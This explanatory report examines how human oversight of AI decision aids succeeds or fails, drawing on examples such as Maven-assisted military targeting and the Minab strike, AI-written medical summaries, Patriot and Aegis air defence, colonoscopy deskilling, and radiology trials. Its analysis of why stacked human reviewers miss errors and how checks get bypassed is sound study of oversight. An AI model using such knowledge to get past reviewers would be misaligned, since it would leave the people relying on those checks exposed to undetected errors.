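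Shabibi's narrower conclusion, that the data contain no evidence that AI made the strikes less harmful, holds up better. But the data don't rule out that AI reduced the harm, because strikes under the looser rules might have killed even more people without Maven.

Individual strikes can be more informative if they become known. During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor said that he and his two friends, who both died, were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. No public information shows what the commander saw or heard about the vehicle before treating it as a threat.

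In another case, a Centcom official publicly linked Maven to specific strikes in Iraq, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty from them, according to Airwars. Disclosures like these are too rare for anyone to estimate an error rate from them.

### Why more reviewers may not help

An obvious response to a disaster is to add another reviewer. If three reviewers work independently and each catches 70% of wrong targets, a wrong target gets past all three only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

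But suppose they all read the same record, and some errors are invisible in it. A school that the record lists as a naval building looks like a naval building to each of them. Let s be the share of errors that nobody could find from the record, and m the chance that one reviewer misses an error that is visible there. If the reviewers are otherwise independent, then for n reviewers:

Pr(all miss) = s + (1 − s) × mⁿ

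The second term shrinks quickly as reviewers join, but s stays the same. In every row of this table, a single reviewer catches 70% of errors overall.

| Errors invisible in the record | One reviewer misses | Three miss | Ten miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 2.7% | Less than 0.001% |
| 10% | 30% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 30% | 20.2% | 20.0% |
| 30% | 30% | 30.0% | 30.0% |

A military that knew only that each reviewer catches 70% couldn't tell which row it was in.

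When choosing an extra check, it matters more whether it uses different evidence than how skilled the checker is. In the 20% row, a fourth reviewer who reads the same record reduces the misses from 20.2% to 20.0%. A less skilled fourth reviewer who ignored the record and looked at a fresh satellite image would reduce them to about 10%, even if they caught only half of all errors, including half of the invisible ones.

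Minab shows how this can happen with real staff. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders traditionally all help approve a target. Albergotti notes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared current images with older ones. If a school has been misidentified as a naval headquarters, a lawyer may correctly judge that a naval headquarters is a lawful target and still approve an attack on the school.

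Commanders can also order target vetting, in which officials review new imagery and disagreements over what a site is. Centcom vetted targets before the war, according to the Los Angeles Times. But officials could treat the 2019 remark as a disagreement only if someone knew where to find it.

A shared source can also make a false claim look better supported than it is. Suppose 1 in 100 ships like the Chinese one carries weapons components, and a ship that carries them is 20 times as likely to prompt an alarming report as one that doesn't. After one report, the chance that the ship is carrying components is about 17%. After two independent reports, it is about 80%. If the second report restates the first, the chance is still about 17%. A commander who receives the same chatbot finding from two offices, in two properly formatted documents, may easily believe the higher number.

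### Summaries of medical records

Hospitals face a similar problem when software summarises a patient's record. A note might read "daughter thinks he had a rash after penicillin as a child, never tested". The software could shorten this to "penicillin allergy", which might keep the patient from getting the best antibiotic, or leave it out, which might expose him to a dangerous reaction. The next doctor may then copy the summary into a referral, which other software may summarise again.

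In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), clinicians checked summaries of 100 emergency visits. Of the summaries GPT-4 wrote, 10% contained inaccuracies, 42% contained invented material, and 47% left out clinically relevant information. Only a third had none of these faults. Newer models may do better than GPT-4, so these rates are a poor guide to what a hospital would see today.

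Doctors also leave things out. *Physician- and Large Language Model–Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) compared summaries of 100 hospital stays written by physicians and by a language model. Reviewers found an average of 2.9 errors in the model's summaries and 1.8 in the physicians'. They judged the overall quality of the two to be about the same, but rated the model's summaries as more concise and coherent and less comprehensive. A coherent but incomplete summary is worrying when the reader has no time to open the record, because nothing in it shows that something is missing.

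Omissions are also harder to catch than false statements. A doctor who doubts the statement "takes warfarin" can search the record for warfarin, but if the summary leaves warfarin out, nothing in it prompts the doctor to search. Linking each statement to its source therefore helps doctors catch false statements but does almost nothing to reveal omissions. Having a senior doctor approve the summary after a junior one doesn't help much either if neither opens the record.

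### Keeping the date and the source attached

No experiment has tested the following remedies on real targeting decisions, so the case for them rests on how these failures happened.

The simplest remedy is to show the age of the information beside the claim it supports. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times after 2019 without correcting its entry, so a label with the date of the last review could have been falsely reassuring. A better label would show when anyone last confirmed the building's use, and from what evidence, for example "military use last confirmed 2012, from one satellite image".

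Staff in a hurry will also stop noticing age labels if 600 of 1,000 targets carry a red date. The label needs to trigger an action, such as removing a target from the list until someone has examined a recent image. That would slow down an attack, and commanders may sometimes have good reason to accept the risk of relying on an old image when a mobile launcher is about to fire. It's much harder to justify striking a fixed building without waiting for a new image.

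Each sentence that comes from AI needs a mark that describes its basis and survives copying and reformatting, such as "Cargo identified by a chatbot from the manifest. No specialist has checked this." An officer who reads that knows whom to call before launching aircraft. A line at the top of the document, such as "prepared with AI assistance", would give the reader nothing to check and would be nearly useless once most reports carried it. In the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, wrong advice did similar damage whether it carried an AI or a human label, which is another reason to doubt that a bare label would protect anyone.

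American intelligence analysts already have to describe the quality of their sources and separate evidence from judgement under ICD 203, the directive with the standard probability words. A companion directive, ICD 206, requires them to cite sources in finished analysis. But officials told CNN that the American government has no single standard for verifying AI-generated information before people act on it. A workable standard could treat a chatbot's answer as an analyst's inference and never as a source. The analyst would have to open the manifest and cite it directly. To claim support from a second source, the analyst would have to show that it wasn't derived from the first.

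This takes time, and agencies adopted these tools largely to save time. They could apply the full requirement only to reports that might lead to the use of force, which would have included the report about the ship.

### Looking for a reason not to strike

After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target", according to one unnamed person who spoke to Bloomberg. The functions also flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human reviewers may have missed, and have already caught some anomalies. There is no other public evidence about them, and nobody has published how many wrong targets they catch, how many sound ones they flag by mistake, or which sources they search.

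Searching for disqualifying facts is promising because planners start with things that should stop the attack, such as a school, a clinic, a new wall or an entry in a business directory. Planners usually ask whether a site fits the campaign's aims, so they look for signs of military use, and an old record can contain many of them.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and that the check flags 8 of them along with 5% of the 990 correct ones. At an hour each, staff could examine the roughly 58 flagged targets in 58 hours, instead of 1,000 for the whole list, so a team of eight could finish in a day. Only about one flag in seven would be right, but examining a mistaken flag takes only an hour, while missing a wrong target could kill a hundred people. Two wrong targets would remain among the 942 without a flag, and staff would probably examine those less carefully than before.

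How well a check works depends on which sources it uses. A check that reread only the targeting database would have found nothing wrong at Minab. To find the error, it would have needed the analyst's remark in the unconnected tool, a recent image, or the school's website. Some targeting experts hope to add automated comparisons with public sources such as Google Maps, and the Los Angeles Times reports that the Pentagon has begun an AI project along these lines. Public maps also have gaps, particularly in poor or closed countries, and an enemy could add a false school to protect a real base.

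The new functions could also strengthen the expectation that seems to have failed in February, because staff who wrongly believed that Maven looked for stale intelligence now have some reason to believe it. A screen without a flag should therefore list what the software searched and what it couldn't: "No school or clinic found on public maps. No satellite image since 2019." The officer could see from the second sentence that the absence of a warning means very little.

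Hospitals could do the same for summaries. Separate software could search the full record for a fixed list of facts that would change treatment, such as allergies, blood thinners, pregnancy and kidney failure, and compare them with the summary. It should work from the original notes so that it can find what the summary left out. When it finds a conflict, it should show the doctor the original line with its date, including the words "never tested".

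## Do training, experience and personal responsibility protect judgement?

Even a good display will sometimes leave out the fact that matters, and hospitals and armed forces then rely on the professional to notice. They expect this because the professional is trained, has years of experience, or will have to answer for the result. Each of these helps under some conditions, but wrong outputs still mislead trained, experienced and accountable people.

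### What AI courses have changed

The physicians in both trials by Qazi and colleagues had AI training. In the first trial, errors planted in the AI's advice still lowered their scores. In the second, showing a traffic light and an accuracy figure beside the advice raised scores. Neither trial had an untrained group, so the effect of the training can't be measured, but a change to the screen could still add to whatever the training achieved.

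Doctors can learn from a lecture that the software is wrong in 2% of cases, but they need to have seen its mistakes to recognise one. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year medical students that combined a lecture on AI's limits with an exercise using a chatbot.

People learn about a system's mistakes very slowly in ordinary work. Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 scans with software that is wrong in 2% of them, and later learns the truth about one case in ten. She would discover only 2 of the software's 20 mistakes. A simulation could show her 20 planted errors in a day, mixed with enough correct outputs that she doesn't learn to reject everything. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations with deliberately wrong advice, and a pause whenever the AI conflicts with what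 the clinician finds at the bedside. These recommendations are not trial results. The nearest supporting evidence is from Li and Steyvers, whose participants learned over repeated trials to correct for a system that misstated its confidence.

Professionals also need feedback on their own overrides, and in medicine that feedback is uneven. A biopsy gives an answer within days, but a patient sent home may come back years later or never. Doctors therefore learn quickly about false alarms and slowly about missed cancers. A hospital could correct for this by following up a random sample of cases in which the doctor and the software disagreed, and of cases in which neither flagged a problem. If doctors were shown only their failed overrides, they would mostly learn to stop overriding.

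Daily work can even train people to dismiss warnings. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiation therapy machine that often halted with obscure error messages. The messages rarely meant anything, and operators had to press "P" to proceed, sometimes dozens or hundreds of times a day. During a real malfunction, one operator restarted the machine several times and unknowingly gave the patient repeated overdoses.

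### Patriot and Aegis

An organisation also trains people through the settings it treats as normal and the drills it repeats. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a CSET report by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), compares two American air-defence systems with similar automation, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both can identify aircraft as friendly or hostile under set rules, pick out threats and fire without human input, though a person can stop them.

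| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual way of working | Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Several sailors help identify each aircraft, and can do so by hand even in an automatic mode |
| Training | Critics said it stressed rote drills over judgement | A 1991 manual warned that the identification equipment might be faulty |
| Best-known disaster | Two allied aircraft shot down in 2003, with three deaths | Iran Air Flight 655 shot down in 1988, with 290 deaths |

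The Patriot missile system had done well in the 1991 Gulf War, and its crews learned to react fast and trust it. In the 2003 Iraq War, two of the 11 Patriot launches brought down allied aircraft, according to Breaking Defense. In some incidents during the 2003 war, the system was in a semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed an attack on an aircraft that Patriot had misidentified. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, concluded that such a system is fully automatic in practice if its crew is poorly trained, whatever mode it is in.

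Better training might have helped those crews, but Patriot would still have given them the wrong label. The Defense Science Board, which reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005, also found fault with its displays, software and operating rules.

The comparison can't show which approach is safer. The Army preferred automatic operation because a crew facing a ballistic missile has very little time, and the disasters happened in different wars. Nobody has compared the disasters with the number of correct decisions in each service.

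The Navy manual shows that people can distrust a machine without being careful. It warned sailors that an aircraft's failure to identify itself might be due to faulty equipment, but it also told them to assume the aircraft was an enemy if time was short and they couldn't get the correct response. A crew that followed this advice would doubt the equipment and might still fire. Training therefore has to cover how to act when the equipment may be wrong, as well as how to recognise that it may be.

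### Why novices gain most and lose most

Correct advice helps novices more because they have more wrong answers to fix. It is less obvious why wrong advice should hurt them more, since they have fewer right answers to lose. The reason is that they are worse at recognising wrong advice, so they give up a larger share of the right answers they do have. An invented example shows how this works:

| | Novice | Expert |
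|---|---|---|
| Right without the system | 60% | 85% |
| Switches from a wrong answer to right advice | 80% of the time | 60% of the time |
| Switches from a right answer to wrong advice | 60% of the time | 20% of the time |
| Gain when the system is right | 32 points | 9 points |
| Loss when the system is wrong | 36 points | 17 points |

If the system is right in 90% of cases, the novice's accuracy rises from 60% to about 85%, and the expert's from 85% to about 91%. The novice benefits overall if the system is right more than 53% of the time, but the expert benefits only if it is right more than 65% of the time. So a single wrong output harms the novice more, but a mediocre system is more likely to reduce the expert's overall accuracy.

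Several studies suggest that AI influences less experienced readers more. Cırıl and colleagues cite a Taiwanese experiment in which the most junior readers improved most with AI, and the mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong suggestions misled inexperienced radiologists most. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, those with more training had about 91% lower odds of automation bias. That estimate is very rough because the sample was so small, and the residents read written descriptions instead of images.

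Other results are less reassuring about experts. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet, reports no statistically significant differences by expertise in its overreliance results. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, argue that experts have no special protection because complacency is partly learned from using a system that usually works. They describe a 2023 experiment in which AI improved clinicians' accuracy overall, but nearly half of the remaining errors were linked to its misleading advice. Clinicians at every level of expertise were vulnerable, and in interviews all of them denied that the AI had misled them. A hospital therefore can't rely on asking its experts whether AI misleads them.

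The type of error probably explains some of the disagreement, since the experienced British mammogram readers handled false marks well but missed many of the cancers that the AI had missed.

### Do experts keep their skill?

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a 2026 survey of American health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Most of the direct evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

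*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen. They switched it on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with those from the three months after.

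| | Before AI | After AI, software off | After AI, software on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the difference. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous growths.

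Lost skill may not be the only reason detection fell in the second period. The last column shows that these doctors found fewer adenomas with the software than they had earlier found without it, even though such software raises detection by about 8 points on average in randomised trials. After Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The study had no data on how long each search took.

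The fall was also concentrated among the five women doctors, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, accounting for about two-thirds of the missing detections. The 14 men's rate dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. A group with an unusually high rate in one period will often have a more ordinary rate in the next, with or without AI.

A later Norwegian trial tested for the same effect and did not find it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

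| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did significantly better with AI, but neither group's unaided detection had changed significantly by the end of the trial, after adjustment for differences between patients. The trial therefore found no lasting loss of skill or lasting learning. It can't rule out a moderate loss, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall in unaided detection from 28% to about 23%.

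The two studies may both be right. When the Polish doctors worked without AI, they were still using it on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI may lower unaided performance only for as long as doctors keep using it. If so, doctors at a hospital that kept the software would perform worse whenever it failed. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline, though the doctors' growing experience could have hidden a loss.

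The effect on people who learn with AI from the start is even less certain. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI had better results in later colonoscopies, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, which pooled five randomised trials, calls later performance without AI the priority question for research.

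Some lost skills don't matter. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues who trained in keyhole surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they no longer need to. In Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, the gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad replies to this kind of argument that AI needs long-term human supervision, because its performance can change as the world changes.

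How much a loss of skill matters also depends on how often people work without the system. Suppose doctors start with a detection rate of 28%, and using the software raises it by 8 points when the software is on but lowers it by 6 points when it is off. Patients as a group then benefit if the software is on in more than 43% of examinations. But Budzyń and colleagues point out that earlier trials may have compared AI with doctors whose unaided detection had already fallen. If the 8 points are added to a reduced rate of 22%, the software has to be on in more than 75% of examinations for patients to benefit. Neither calculation includes the skill of catching the software's mistakes while it is running, which neither colonoscopy study measured.

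### Who answers for the decision?

Making a professional responsible might encourage more careful checking. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* reports a 2026 experiment by Liu and Wu in which 96 physicians diagnosed ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing examination. After making each diagnosis, the physicians saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons, and could revise their answer if the two differed. Each of four groups of 24 physicians read a different description of how responsibility was divided between physicians and the AI's developers.

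| What the group read | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| No statement about responsibility | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Responsibility is shared equally | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Reminders about responsibility when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Full responsibility made no detectable difference, though an effect of up to about 9 points in either direction can't be ruled out. Equal sharing left physicians far too confident, and their lower accuracy could be due to chance. The reminders raised accuracy by 12.5 points over the group with no statement (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7).

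The reminders may have worked because they came at the right moment rather than because they mentioned responsibility. The experiment had no group that saw only "You and the AI disagree, please check again", which would have helped separate the two explanations. The results are also hard to interpret because the groups with reminders and with equal sharing started out about equally accurate and revised their answers about equally often, yet finished 22 points apart in accuracy, so they must have changed different answers or changed them in different ways. Liu and Wu did not report results separately for right and wrong AI advice, so it is unclear whether the reminders helped physicians catch the AI's mistakes. The experiment was small, had no real patients, and did not measure how responsible anyone felt.

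There is also a case against blaming the last person in the chain, because it gives the institution somebody to punish and less reason to ask why the screen was misleading or the workload too high. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita quote the transport researcher David Zipper's objection that blaming road users for crashes implies nobody else could have prevented them. Janhonen and colleagues describe how this can happen in hospitals. A company sells its product as decision support, but clinicians are too busy to assess the output and adopt it anyway. The software then in effect makes the decision, though the doctor is still formally responsible for it.

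Personal responsibility still has a purpose. Somebody needs the authority to refuse, and a doctor who ignored clear evidence despite having plenty of time to consider it may deserve blame. But a person can be responsible for an outcome without controlling it. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who remain responsible throughout a catapult launch even though they keep their hands off the stick because the computer flies it more safely.

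Blame can also make decisions worse. Suppose a doctor disagrees with the software and thinks she has a 70% chance of being right. If her hospital punishes a wrong override three times as severely as a wrong acceptance, her expected penalty is 0.9 for overriding (30% × 3) and 0.7 for accepting (70% × 1). She protects herself by accepting an answer she thinks is probably wrong. If the hospital mainly punished wrong acceptances, she would reject too much good advice instead.

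In February 2026, Brazil's Federal Council of Medicine issued a rule that leaves the final decision with the doctor and forbids punishing doctors who refuse an algorithm's guidance. The GZH newspaper column *A mão que sabia ver e desaprendeu* (2026) welcomes the rule but points out that it can't give doctors the skill they need to disagree.

### What the screen still has to supply

Training can partly make up for a display that is hard to interpret. A doctor can learn, for example, that an empty prediction set means the model is unsure, not that the patient is well. But training is a poor reason to leave the display unclear, because staff change jobs and forget what they learned, and a software update can make it obsolete.

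Experienced professionals can compensate for a system's false marks when they can see the evidence themselves. Experience is a much weaker substitute for a second, independent search, which catches cases the system fails to mark. A hospital that relies on experts to take over when the software fails also has to schedule regular work without the software and measure how well the experts do.

Holding professionals responsible can't replace evidence or time. The one form of responsibility that seemed to help was a reminder of it when the professional and the software disagreed. That reminder is part of the display, and it works only if the software has recorded the professional's own answer first. A targeting officer with two and a half minutes for each site and a map that doesn't show how old its information is has no good way to find a ten-year-old mistake, even if a court would later hold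 that officer responsible for it.

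## If the system is more accurate, why keep a human judgement?

In many experiments, when the software was better than the person at a task, the two together tended to do worse than the software alone. Yet hospitals that keep a doctor between the software and the patient usually expect the doctor to correct the software's mistakes without losing much of its benefit.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The second comparison is slightly biased against the combination, because when the person and the AI are about equally good, chance determines which one scores higher and becomes the benchmark. But chance can't explain the main pattern.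 The combination beat people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, and fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents collect and analyse later experiments with generative AI, and the result was similar. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, but the two analyses agree and share almost no studies.

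The best-known medical example is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without access to GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the scores. The table adds two later trials that also allow a comparison with the AI alone. Scores in different rows come from different tests, so they can't be compared.

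| Trial | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 (GPT-4) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues (GPT-4 set up as a collaborator) | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues (Llama 4 with medical sources) | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The 87.5% is calculated from the counts Chanda and colleagues report. Goh and colleagues thought physicians might have lacked practice questioning GPT-4, and Everett and colleagues designed their AI collaborator in response. It only partly closed the gap. Goh's group also ran a trial on treatment decisions, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, in which 92 physicians scored higher with GPT-4. But they took longer, and *AI Consilium* notes that they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

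Newer models have not changed this. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised study with GPT-5.4 in which 101 American generalist physicians wrote plans for the kind of case that doctors refer to specialists. Access to AI raised their scores, but they still scored below leading models working alone. Those who used GPT-5.4 averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it per case and often left its good recommendations out of their plans.

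If the physicians had included everything GPT-5.4 recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and GPT-5.4's contributions. So the physicians knew things that GPT-5.4 had not mentioned. But GPT-5.4 probably mentions less in a short exchange than when asked for a full plan, so this doesn't show that the physicians could have improved on the best AI.

### Why accurate advice did not help radiologists

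Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the cause in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists estimated the chance that a chest X-ray showed various abnormalities. Sometimes they also saw an AI's estimate, the patient's clinical history (which the AI never had), or both. Their estimates were judged against a standard set by five experienced chest radiologists.

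The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of AI and radiologist would have been more accurate than 86% of them. The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, but on average became no more accurate. Seeing the AI's estimate made them more accurate when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and less accurate when it was unsure. By contrast, the clinical history brought their estimates about 4% closer to the standard.

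Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula to the way the radiologists combined the AI's estimate with their own:

log odds of final estimate = 0.26 × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + 0.88 × log odds of own estimate

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more often the AI gives such an estimate when the abnormality is present than when it is absent. An ideal judge would give both terms a weight of 1 but count only the new part of the AI's evidence. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated all of its evidence as new, even though they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray.

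Suppose 10% of patients have the abnormality. A radiologist estimates 20% for one patient, and the AI estimates 2% from signs that the radiologist hasn't noticed. Combining the two correctly gives about 4%, but the formula predicts that the radiologist will settle on 16%.

In another patient, the radiologist and the AI both estimate a 40% chance of disease from the same faint shadow. The AI's estimate adds no new information, so the radiologist should stay at 40%. But because 40% is far above the usual 10%, the radiologist takes the AI's estimate as further evidence of disease and moves to 53%. An AI's uncertain estimate can do harm in this way, and telling radiologists to trust the AI more could make the error worse. If they gave full weight to both estimates and still counted the shadow twice, they would end up at 80%.

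Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, express the same idea as a general rule:

benefit of AI advice = value of what the AI adds to the person's knowledge − loss from combining the two badly

In this model, people always double-count the evidence they share with the AI. If the person and the AI rely on mostly different evidence, the AI's advice still helps. If they share a moderate amount, advice from a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and only a strong AI improves them. If they share nearly all of it, either the person or the AI should decide alone. In all three situations, the AI alone eventually does best if it keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. This result comes from a simplified model, but it fits the experiments so far.

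### When a person can improve on the system

A person and a system together can do better than either alone only if the person is sometimes right when the system is wrong. This can happen because the person has information the system lacks, or because the two make different mistakes. The person must also be able to tell which cases those are, and the result usually depends on how well they do this.

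Suppose again that a system is right 90% of the time and a doctor 80% of the time, with independent errors. In 1,000 yes-or-no cases they disagree 260 times, with the system right in 180 and the doctor in 80. Someone who settled every disagreement correctly would get 980 cases right. But if the doctor settles half of them correctly, the pair gets 850 right, compared with 900 for the system alone. To beat the system, the doctor has to settle more than 180 of the 260 disagreements (69%) correctly.

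The required share rises as the system improves. Here the doctor is always right in 800 of the 1,000 cases:

| System alone | Disagreements where the system is right | Disagreements where the doctor is right | Share the doctor must settle correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% right | 180 | 80 | More than 69% |
| 95% right | 190 | 40 | More than 83% |
| 98% right | 196 | 16 | More than 92% |
| 99% right | 198 | 8 | More than 96% |

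In every row, the doctor could correct some of the system's mistakes, but a doctor who can't recognise them will do more harm than good by trying. When the physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues disagreed with the software and one of the two was right, the physicians ended with the right answer 64% of the time, which is better than chance. But the software was right in 78% of these disagreements, so they would have been right more often if they had always accepted its answer.

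People seem to be better at judging when to overrule an AI if they are good at the task themselves. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and both together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and both together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people who know a subject well also know when to trust themselves.

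Information that the system lacks is especially valuable because it often shows the person where the system will go wrong. A doctor who knows that a patient stopped taking a drug last week, although the record still lists it, knows which warning to ignore. If the doctor is only better than the software at reading some X-rays, they have no such clue to which ones it will misread. The advantage of having extra information may not last. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the main obstacles to training AI on clinical histories are logistics and privacy law, and developers may overcome both.

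Hospitals know little about how well doctors settle disagreements with AI in practice. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked nearly 400 radiologists reading more than 100,000 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. Some rejected half of them, while others accepted nearly all. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found and the patient was scanned again within 30 days, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot in 54% of the follow-up scans. The AI may have been right about many of these patients, but treatment could have dissolved some of the clots before the second scan.

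### Dividing the cases

If radiologists are bad at combining the AI's opinion with their own, a hospital can assign each case to either the AI or a radiologist, depending on which is likely to handle it better. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how to do this, counting the harm from mistakes and the cost of a radiologist's time, which they put at $10 per patient. When a missed abnormality costs less than about $100, the AI should handle almost every case. When it costs far more, radiologists should handle about half, mostly without seeing the AI's estimate. If radiologists combined the evidence perfectly, many more cases should go to a radiologist who sees the AI's estimate.

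Software can also learn how to divide the cases, an approach called learning to defer. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) describes a router trained on 324 chest X-rays from a public dataset, which came from the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. For each possible condition, the router chose between the AI, the radiologists, and the radiologists with the AI's output. It was right 97.5% of the time and sent 38% of cases to people, while each of the three options was right about 92% of the time when used for every case.

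When the router could choose only between the AI and unaided radiologists, it did no better than the AI alone. Agarwal and colleagues, by contrast, found little use for radiologists with AI. The results may differ because Sun and colleagues averaged the estimates of up to ten radiologists into one, which removes many individual mistakes but which few hospitals could do for each patient. Sun and colleagues' best routers needed only the condition in question as input, so a hospital might get much of the benefit from a fixed list of who handles which condition, though nobody has tested that on new patients.

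Dividing cases between radiologists and an AI model worked for staging liver scarring from CT scans. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the model was better at early scarring. The division reduced the number of cases radiologists had to assess by 74% to 92%.

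Deferral has its own risks. A router can't pass on a case if it doesn't detect that the AI is likely to be wrong. The person who receives a case may also misinterpret the AI's abstention, as many clinicians did in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) concludes from that experiment that deferral moves errors without removing them. That is too strong as a general claim, since the liver and chest X-ray results show that dividing cases well between AI and people can reduce errors. But hospitals need to measure what people do with the cases they receive.

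### The Swedish screening trial

The strongest evidence for dividing the work comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast screening programme. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there, and they did so without AI in the control group. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains.

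The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups between April 2021 and December 2022, then followed them for two years. They mainly wanted to know whether AI would increase interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates in the table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

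| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

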